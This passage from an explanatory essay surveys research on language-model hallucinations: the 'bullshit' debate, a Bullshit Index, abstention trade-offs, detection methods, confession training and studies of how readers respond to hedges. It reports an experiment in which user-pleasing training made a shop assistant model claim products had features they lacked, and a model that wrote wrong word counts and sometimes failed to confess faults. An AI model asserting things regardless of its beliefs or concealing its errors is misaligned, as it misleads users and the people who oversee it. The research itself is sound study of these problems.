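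Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and that the concept loses its moral force without one. An actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to the truth of the lines but isn't bullshitting. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* similarly objects that the concept doesn't apply to non-agents. These replies work against the charge of hard bullshit but are weaker against soft bullshit, which Hicks and his colleagues defined as requiring no motive. Someone who rejects the label can also still worry about indifference to the truth.

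Routledge's other reply is more damaging. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one. A model can therefore track the truth indirectly, and how well it does so depends on its data and training. The comparison also suggests that a model will be unreliable where its training text contains little information, as with birthdays, just as a compass is unreliable near the magnetic poles. Routledge (2025) adds in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that earlier published replies had answered the Glasgow argument only in part or not on its own terms.

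The prediction about databases has turned out half right. Search did stop the story about Holmen, but models with search still cite documents that don't support what they write.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into something researchers can measure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its belief, p. They then record whether the model asserts the statement (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0) when talking to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

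BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Take four statements with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that asserts the first two and denies the others has an index of about 0.01. One that asserts the first and third has an index of about 0.86, because its claims have little to do with its beliefs. A consistent liar also scores near 0, so the researchers check the sign of r as well.

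In the researchers' main experiment, a model helped customers in a simulated shop. The model's product data showed that the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted, showed that the item lacked the feature, or didn't specify. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, before and after it was trained to please users.

| Product data | Told the customer it had the feature, before training | After training |
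|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 on a scale of 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues found that the model's answers had become less likely to match what its own probabilities favoured, though the model had not become much more confused about the products.

This supports part of the Glasgow argument, because correcting the model's facts would not have helped. But it also shows that indifference varies in degree and that training can change it substantially, so it isn't simply a consequence of predicting words. The experiment used small, old models and rewarded immediate satisfaction, and its measure of belief is a model output. Repeating it on a current model, before and after training that penalises false claims, would show whether developers can lower the index as easily as they raised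 it.

### What abstention leaves in place

Defenders of management can raise the same objection against prevention, much of which consists of teaching models to decline. A model that answers "I don't know" still lacks the fact. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own methods, since a check that only withdraws a sentence leaves the reader as uninformed as a refusal would. Prasad and colleagues had to train separate probes for retractions and corrections, because a correction must also replace the false claim with a specific true one.

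Declining to answer usually does less damage than giving a false answer, because the person knows to look elsewhere. If ChatGPT had declined to say who Holmen was, hardly anyone would have been worse off. More is lost when the model would have been right. In the double-check experiment, Gemini 3 Pro gave up 10 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 19 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which is likely for drug doses but doubtful for pub quizzes.

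Abstention can also leave the source of the error in place. GPT-5-mini readily invented answers once Kalai and colleagues encouraged it to guess, so its training had only made it withhold them. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a user who asks for a guess and gets a bad one has not been misled. The weakness would be more serious if users could get invented answers just by insisting on an answer, which researchers can test by pressing models on questions they have already declined.

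## How well automatic checks find errors

Training a model to abstain and checking its answers afterwards both require a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Automatic checks look for that signal by comparing several answers to the same question, reading the model's internal activity, looking claims up in outside sources, or having a second model judge the answer. These methods differ enormously in cost, and published tests give conflicting results about how well they work.

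### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually grade a check by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

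AUROC measures discrimination, the ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones. A well-calibrated score can fail to discriminate. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Gal Yona, Mor Geva and Yossi Matias give the example of a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. Conversely, a score of 0.51 for every right answer and 0.50 for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

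A developer can fix poor calibration by rescaling the scores, for instance by reporting 60% wherever the model used to report 90%. Rescaling does not improve discrimination, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and a program relies on discrimination to decide which answers to withhold.

### Comparing the meanings of several answers

Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each word. Their paper, published in *Nature*, is the main source for semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement used in the bank's scheme. (One of them, Lorenz Kuhn, had published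 an earlier version with colleagues in 2023.)

The method has the model answer the same question ten times. Another language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. Finally, the method calculates the entropy of the groups with the same formula as before, −Σ p ln p. If the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

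| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The result is about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, even if they are all wrong. Farquhar stressed this limitation in *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, in Communications of the ACM.

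The grouping step can also go wrong. In one case, the model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated from the exact words, which counts every rephrasing as disagreement, scored 0.69.

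This method takes a lot of computing. The system writes ten extra answers and compares each new one with one member of every existing group. That takes 9 comparisons if all ten agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison checks whether the two answers imply each other. For a long text, the system splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and generates three new answers to every question.

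Later tests have been mixed. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 checks on 17 sets of tasks, using four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. On question answering, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, scored 0.67 to 0.76 on the same questions and needs no extra answers. The study used five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice and reading comprehension questions, which may partly explain semantic entropy's low scores.

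How well a check works also depends on the subject of the questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored 0.88 on trivia for a small Llama model, but 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on medical ones. The model got 64% of the trivia questions right and only 22% of the medical ones, so users needed the check more on the medical questions, where it worked less well.

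### Combining several signals

Weak signals can detect errors better when combined. *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other measures, such as how far answers change when someone rephrases the question. In the paper's own test, semantic entropy alone scored 0.60 and the best run of the combination scored 0.82.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine scores in a way that limits false alarms. They first collect questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose there are 999 of these, and 9 have a semantic entropy at least as high as that of a new question. The new question then gets a p-value of (1 + 9)/(1 + 999) = 0.01, and the other scores each give it a p-value in the same way.

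With four scores and a 10% limit on false alarms, the rule flags the question if the smallest p-value is at most about 0.012, the second smallest is at most 0.024, the third smallest is at most 0.036, or the largest is at most 0.048. (These figures leave out a safety margin.) One very unusual score is therefore enough, and so are several moderately unusual ones. If the set of correctly answered questions is large enough, the false-alarm rate will very probably stay within the limit.

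This is useful to an organisation that knows how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. But the guarantee doesn't cover how many errors the check will catch, and it holds only while new questions resemble those in the original set.

### Reading the model's internal activity

While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (8,192 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to a false statement. The weights come from training on labelled examples.

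In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had five open models write answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each item as supported or not, which gave about 25,000 labelled answers. Getting these labels was the expensive part. An item's score is the highest score of any token in it, because the error may sit in a single token, such as the last two digits of "born in 2002".

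They also trained a stronger version that makes small adjustments to the model itself. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were as follows.

| Type of answer | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Linear probe (AUROC) | Stronger probe (AUROC) | Errors the stronger probe caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
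| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The mathematics result is surprising because the training labels concerned names and dates. It suggests that the probes pick up something more general about correctness. But transfer has limits, since probes trained only on short answers did about 0.10 worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

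The probes also look mainly for invented items, but many errors connect real things incorrectly. In MacIsaac's case, the fiddler was real and the conviction was real but belonged to another man, so there was no made-up name to find. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this gap and don't consider the probes reliable enough for products.

Probes need little computing time. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that one well-known probe adds about a tenth of a second per answer and a more elaborate one adds 1.2 seconds, while a rival method needs ten more answers from the model. However, a probe has to read some model's internal activity. OpenAI could run one on ChatGPT itself, but a hospital that buys access to ChatGPT would have to pass each finished answer through an open model and run the probe there, at extra cost. Obeso and colleagues found that this works almost as well as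 probing the model that wrote the answer.

### Test collections that give the answer away

Some of the highest published scores for probes are weaker evidence that they detect errors than they seem. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on questions from HaluEval, a popular test collection, where no sampling method scored above 0.55. Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored 0.98 on HaluEval with a program that only compares the wording of the answers, without using a model.

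They trace the problem to how researchers built the tests. In four of the six collections they examined, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one written in advance. The two differ in style, so a probe can learn the style of the false answers without detecting anything about the information stored in the model. The difference is largest in HaluEval and smallest in TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, where the word-comparison program scored 0.69. The probes that reached 0.997 on HaluEval scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on TruthfulQA, so wording alone probably doesn't account for all their success.

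The other two collections, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contain freely written answers that someone labelled afterwards. On HaluBench, the two best probes scored about 0.91, while every method that used no labelled examples scored close to chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

*OpenHalDet* reports much better results on the same RAGTruth tasks, with the best probe for each model scoring between 0.70 and 0.84. Li, Fang and colleagues had each model write new answers and had GPT-4o-mini label them, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used labels by human experts. The probes in *OpenHalDet* may therefore partly have learned to predict GPT-4o-mini's labels. A weaker explanation is that probes work better on text written by the model they read, since Obeso and colleagues found that probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 when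 they moved from one model's text to another's. Testing the probes on the same answers with both kinds of labels would show whether the labels explain the difference.

*OpenHalDet* found that no method was best on every task. On question answering, the top probe for each model scored 0.78 to 0.82. The best check scored 0.88 to 0.93 when models chose and called software tools, but only 0.67 to 0.70 on summaries of news articles. A company can therefore infer little about how well a check will work on summaries from a high score on trivia.

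### Looking claims up, or asking a second model

In claim-by-claim verification, a program splits the text into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. Because the evidence comes from outside the model that wrote the text, this method can catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time. The method is slow because, as Obeso and colleagues note, one sentence may contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls.

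The researchers measured the accuracy of their own labelling system, which works similarly, by inserting 904 errors into 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. The system, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items they had left unchanged. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 50 false ones, these rates would mean catching 40 errors and raising 150 false alarms. Newer models probably do better. The labelling errors also affect what the probe results mean, because an AUROC of 0.90 measures agreement with labels from this same imperfect system.

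Checks that rely on outside evidence can also go wrong, as with the articles about the other MacIsaac. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, warn that these checks are extremely sensitive to the quality of the sources.

Asking a language model whether the answer is true uses fewer resources than searching. The model that wrote the answer can do this itself. In the *Nature* experiments, the probability that a model gave to "true" when asked about its own answer had an AUROC of 0.70. In *OpenHalDet*, a similar method scored 0.68 to 0.77 on question answering and did better than semantic entropy on all four models. Having the model state its confidence scored 0.62 to 0.68.

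With a separate judge, a model doesn't have to check its own answers, but the judge needs to have learned the relevant facts. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 evaluation in which language models performed poorly at finding errors in other models' answers. Obeso and colleagues found that all their probes did worse on text by larger models, perhaps because that text includes true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned. A judge for the strongest available model would need to be about as capable as that model, and it could still make the same mistakes.

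(Judges do much better when someone gives them the right answer. GPT-4o-mini labels answers in *OpenHalDet* this way, but comparing an answer with a reference is a far easier job than checking it from memory.)

| Check | What it needs | Extra work for a short answer | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Only the model's answers | Ten more answers and 9 to 45 comparisons | Those the model repeats |
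| Trained probe | The internal activity of that model or another, and labelled examples | From almost nothing to about a second | Those unlike its training examples |
| Claim-by-claim verification | Good sources | Several searches and model calls for each claim | Those the sources contain or don't cover |
| Second model as judge | The text of the answer | One model call | Those the judge would make too |

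### What imperfect discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for short factual questions and found that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. The best score for GPT-4 on medical questions was 0.79. They then asked what such a score would mean for a developer who wants a model to withhold doubtful answers.

One simulation generated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher, but the two groups overlapped, and the AUROC was 0.71. The scores were also rescaled until their calibration was nearly perfect, so any remaining problem had to come from how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. With these scores, withholding the lowest-scoring answers until only 5% of all questions got a wrong answer meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

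| AUROC | Right answers discarded | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No withholding | 0% | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | about 54 | 5 | about 41 |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | more than 71 | 5 | fewer than 24 |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers. In the row for 0.71, users get 41 answers and 5 of them are wrong, which is about 12%. Reducing that share to 5% would mean discarding far more right answers, about 97% of them on the curves the simulation used, although a result this extreme depends heavily on the exact shape of the curves.

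### Whether the gap is fundamental

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models' difficulty in telling what they know from what they don't may be fundamental. They argue that most progress on factual questions has come from teaching models more facts, and that models have become little better at making this distinction. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of question and models that are confidently wrong. They also plotted current models' results on a test of obscure facts and found none that combined many right answers with few wrong ones.

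The double-check experiment provides a test of the simulation. In that experiment, four models from late 2025 withheld answers that differed between two attempts. The last column below shows how many right answers each model would lose, according to the simulation's curves, if it removed the same share of its errors as the double-check did.

| Model | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost | Loss predicted at an AUROC of 0.71 |
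|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% | 9% |

An AUROC of 0.71 is therefore too pessimistic for at least three of these models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lost well under half as many right answers as the simulation predicts, but they still lost one in seven of their right answers, and about a third of their errors got through. On this evidence the gap is real, but its size varies from model to model, which one would not expect if the limit were fixed.

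The scores of newer models are mixed evidence on whether knowledge has grown faster than awareness of its limits. Claude Fable 5.2 fits that view. It gets 79 of 100 hard questions right, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nearly half as many wrong answers as its predecessor, with about the same number of right ones. On the simulation's curves, withholding that many wrong answers would have meant also withholding about 9 of its 55 right ones. Either its discrimination was better than 0.71, or it had learned enough new facts to replace the right answers it withheld. The Gemini 4 models rarely answer wrongly, but nobody can calculate how many right answers they withhold as a result without knowing how many questions they would get right if told to guess.

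Yona and colleagues also discuss the view that models represent the truth internally and that better probes will extract it. They overstate the case when they say that an AUROC of 0.95 is far above anything reported for questions that depend on knowledge, because the probe of Obeso and colleagues had already reached 0.98 on trivia. But trivia questions mostly concern well-known facts. When Obeso and colleagues used their probes to make Llama-3.3-70B withhold doubtful answers to obscure questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant withholding about half of the right answers.

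How much improved probes could help probably depends on the kind of error. If a model has never learned someone's birthday, its internal activity may well differ from when it recalls one it has learned, and a better probe could detect that difference. If it has learned a popular misconception from thousands of web pages, its activity may look much the same as it does for a fact. A probe couldn't then tell the two apart, but a search of good sources might still expose the mistake. The conjecture concerns models without tools such as search, so even if it is true, it doesn't limit claim-by-claim verification.

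### Training models to confess

Another approach is to train the model to report its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so the model keeps that reward even if it admits a fault.

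In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, so it doesn't mean the model confessed to 95.6% of its faults. If it misbehaved in half of the tests, for instance, it would have failed to confess to nearly 9% of its faults.

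Yona and colleagues report that the ability to confess did not carry over to hallucinations, and they take this as support for their conjecture. OpenAI is more optimistic in its summary. It lists hallucinations among the behaviours it tested and calls the method broadly effective, but gives no separate figure for hallucinations. It attributes almost all the missed confessions to unclear instructions or to mistakes the model hadn't detected.

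That explanation fits the letter. The model's reasoning before it wrote the letter included a remark that the counts might not be exact, so it already had the information needed for an honest confession. A model that has learned a wrong birthday has no such information, and rewarding honesty can only bring out doubts the model already has. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour and calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

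### Why detectors need examples of falsehoods

Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas studied detection mathematically. In their setting, the set of true statements is one of a list of candidates, and the detector isn't told which. It receives true statements one at a time, and it can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. After each new statement, it guesses whether the model ever hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

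Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting errors is exactly as hard as language identification when the detector receives only true statements. In language identification, a learner sees only valid examples and must work out which language in a collection of candidates they come from. E. Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin later showed that it can be solved only for a very limited range of collections.

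The proof goes in both directions. A learner that can identify the set of truths can test the model's statements against it. Conversely, a working detector can identify the set of truths by examining each candidate set as though it were a model. Candidates that lack one of the true statements shown so far drop out, and the detector eventually rejects those that contain all the truths and some falsehoods. The first candidate left on the list is the right one.

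The earlier example of whole numbers, which may or may not have a floor, shows why true statements aren't enough. Suppose the model will produce any whole number. If there is a floor, the model hallucinates, and if there is none, it doesn't. A detector that settles on "it hallucinates" will be wrong if there is no floor, and one that settles on "it doesn't" will be wrong if the floor lies just below the lowest number shown so far. (The paper's own example, in which the valid statements are the multiples of a hidden number, is actually easy. The smallest number shown will eventually be the hidden number itself. The slip doesn't affect the theorem.)

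Labelled falsehoods change the result. If the detector receives every possible statement in turn, each marked true or false, it can succeed for any collection that one can list. It only has to wait for a statement marked false that the model would also produce, such as −50 in the example.

Both results leave out most of what a developer would want to know. The detector is guaranteed to succeed only "in the limit", with no bound on how many labelled statements it needs. Once it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce, it can be certain that the model hallucinates. Until then, it can't tell whether the model never hallucinates or such a statement has yet to appear. The theorem also doesn't account for computing time and assumes that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of labels, the amount of computation and wrong labels as open problems.

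A larger limitation is that the detector determines only whether a model ever hallucinates, and every current chatbot is already known to do so. The method that succeeds with labels also finds only falsehoods that somebody has already marked, so it cannot assess a new sentence. A probe, by contrast, has to generalise from labelled errors to unlabelled ones.

Karbasi and colleagues say that their theorems explain why feedback from experts has proved so useful. The HaluBench results fit this, since only the probes trained on labelled errors did clearly better than chance. The theorem still allows a check without labels to be useful, because such a check can be right much more often than not without ever reaching certainty. Semantic entropy, for example, uses no labels and scored 0.79 in the *Nature* experiments. For future work, Karbasi and colleagues suggest the looser goal of detecting whether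 the share of false statements exceeds a chosen limit, which would be closer to practice.

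## How readers and reviewers respond to warnings

Yona, Geva and Matias propose that a model that can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones should give its best answer and state honestly how unsure it is. Answering without that warning would sometimes mislead people, and abstaining would withhold much of what the model has learned (52% of its right answers in their simulation). The warning helps only if readers treat a doubtful answer differently from a confident one, and in experiments they have done so only to a limited extent.

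### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues aim for what they call faithful uncertainty, which means that the wording of an answer should match how likely the model would be to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose a user asks where a singer was born. If the model would name Leeds in nearly every attempt, it should answer "Leeds". If it would name Leeds six times in ten and other towns otherwise, it should answer "possibly Leeds, but I'm not sure". The hedge reflects how consistent the model's answers are, so it can be faithful even if the singer was born in Hull.

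To see the appeal, take 100 questions on which a model has 60% confidence and is right 60 times.

| What the model does | Right answers given | Wrong answers without a warning | Wrong answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers plainly | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers with a hedge | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Yona and colleagues compare the last row to a good doctor, whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis she is still testing, not because she is always right.

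They argue that developers can achieve this even if models always make some errors. Avoiding all errors requires a model's answers to match the world, and the model may not contain the information needed for that. Faithfulness only requires its words to match its own internal state, which a developer can measure by asking the same question many times. The developer can then compare the result with how strongly the model hedges, and train the model until the two agree. This internal state could also determine when a model with web access should search instead of answering from memory.

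*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models used few hedges and, when explaining their answers, reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good the explanation was. Training models to express doubt accurately is difficult because an example that teaches a model to doubt a fact becomes a bad example once the model has learned that fact. A model might also learn to hedge in response to superficial cues, such as a rare name in the question, rather than when it is actually uncertain.

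The best evidence on feasibility is mixed. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other subjects they instead tracked consistency, meaning how concentrated a model's probabilities were on one option. Faithful uncertainty requires a model to report its consistency, and the ability to predict it appeared early in training and carried over to new sets of questions. But a model that picks the same wrong option every time will report high confidence in it.

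Yona and colleagues concede that an answer can be faithful but false. If the model would answer "Leeds" ten times out of ten and the singer was born in Hull, then "Leeds" without a hedge is such an answer. They call these errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will remove them.

### Whether a hedged error still counts

Yona and colleagues use the narrow definition of a hallucination as a confident error. This definition is open to the criticism that hedging an error relabels it without correcting it. In the table above, hedging reduces the number of hallucinations from 40 to 0, but the user still receives 40 false answers.

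*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defends the narrow definition of hallucination on the grounds that a confident falsehood is more dangerous than a hedged one, because it gives the reader no cue to check it. Kim, Gal and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had published on hallucination. All but one thought the field should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

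Their labels show how easily such a count can differ from what users experience. They put each question to a model in many wordings, with various instructions and settings, and then give the question a single label. If the model never gets it right but expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is "uncertainty" and not "hallucination". Under that rule, a model could answer the original question with a confident falsehood and admit doubt only when an instruction invited it to, without adding to the hallucination count.

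The criticism is therefore right about the arithmetic. A developer who adopts the narrow definition should also publish the total number of wrong answers and the share that were hedged. But Kim, Gal and colleagues have a good practical reason to separate hedged errors from confident ones. The recent detectors they re-evaluated flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors, so these checks mostly flag answers that already carry a warning.

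Whether a hedged error does less harm than a plain one is a question about readers, and no definition can settle it.

### What hedges do to readers

People notice hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
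| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be noise, though the gap between "not sure" and "sure" is clearly too large for that.

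People in that task had almost nothing to go on except the phrase. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models’ Uncertainty Expression*, studied a task closer to ordinary use. They recruited 404 participants online to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer unaided, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw replies from Microsoft's Copilot, which the researchers had selected so that four were right and four were wrong. For one group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems". A third group saw replies without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI replies.

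First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could have been due to chance. People without AI answered 74% of questions correctly, at least as many as any other group. Splitting the questions by whether the AI was right shows why.

| Group and type of reply | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
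|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI, no hedges | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, plain reply | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedged reply | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, plain reply | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, hedged reply | 83% | 48% |

Random guessing would get half of these questions right. People who read a wrong answer scored considerably below that if the answer had no hedge, and about the same as guessing if it had one.

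There is little sign here that hedging some answers makes readers trust the rest more. People in the two hedging groups got 44% and 33% right when they read a wrong answer with no hedge, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

The hedges in this experiment were assigned at random, so they were not faithful and gave no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges helped because the AI was wrong half of the time, which made any extra doubt useful. With a sufficiently accurate system, random hedges would reduce readers' accuracy overall. A first-person hedge raised readers' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on wrong answers and lowered it by 3.0 points on right ones, so it breaks even when about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong (3.0 ÷ 11.4). Impersonal hedges break even at about 43%.

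These are rough estimates from one experiment, but they suggest a use for faithful uncertainty. If a model is wrong 5% of the time overall, hedging every answer does harm. Hedging only a group of answers where a third are wrong should do some good, provided readers respond as they did in the experiment.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of matching hedges to a model's confidence. In the main experiments, 301 people each rated how likely 40 answers were to be right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kind of question, so it contained useful information about reliability that was missing from the explanations.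 Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The researchers then had the models write replies with low, medium or high stated confidence. They showed participants all combinations and afterwards kept only the ratings for replies whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' ratings came closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They accepted the model's choice 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, whereas the model had been right in 39% of those cases.

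The results of the two experiments are more consistent than they seem. Kim, Liao and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, so participants who doubted an answer had only one alternative, and they could also search the web. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had four options and only their own limited knowledge, so they could suspect an answer was wrong without knowing which one was right. A hedge can alert readers to a possible error, but they still need a way to find the correct answer.

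### When more detail about uncertainty backfires

Web access is not always enough for readers to catch errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave eight difficult medical questions to 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each question came with a reply from GPT-4o-mini, and half the replies were wrong. The same screen had a search panel and links. One group saw plain replies. The other groups also saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole reply, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words to which the model had given a low probability.

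None of the displays made people more accurate. The plain group got 66% of the questions right and the other groups got between 62% and 65%, differences small enough to be chance. In every group, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. The shading slightly increased agreement with the AI, from 67% to 73%. The diagram reduced checking. People clicked a link for 32% of replies, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. One person in that group explained that the tool had already summarised the key information.

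The most likely reason for the difference from the earlier experiment is the quality of the signal. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini itself, and the researchers deliberately kept its tendency to report low uncertainty for wrong answers, so the display reassures people about some of the errors it should warn them of. The diagram also looks like the result of an analysis, which may make readers feel that somebody has already checked the answer. Scores that faithfully reflected the model's uncertainty would reduce the false reassurance, except for errors the model was confident about, but they would not stop the diagram from giving the impression that the answer had been checked.

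Hedges can also discourage people from using a product. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person hedges protected readers best, but people who read them were less inclined to use the system in future, scoring 2.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.3 for those who read no hedges. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. To address the worry that users prefer decisive replies, Yona and colleagues suggest small, local hedges, such as a mark on one date in a long text. The shaded words in the later experiment were a local display of this kind, and they increased agreement, so developers would need to test the idea on readers before relying on it.

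### Disclaimers and citations

A general disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can make people more cautious overall but can't help them choose which answers to check. Villavicencio and colleagues mention an experiment by Metzger and others in which natural-language disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. In their own experiment, many participants who received no uncertainty scores said they checked replies because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. They clicked and searched fairly often but still accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant described verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

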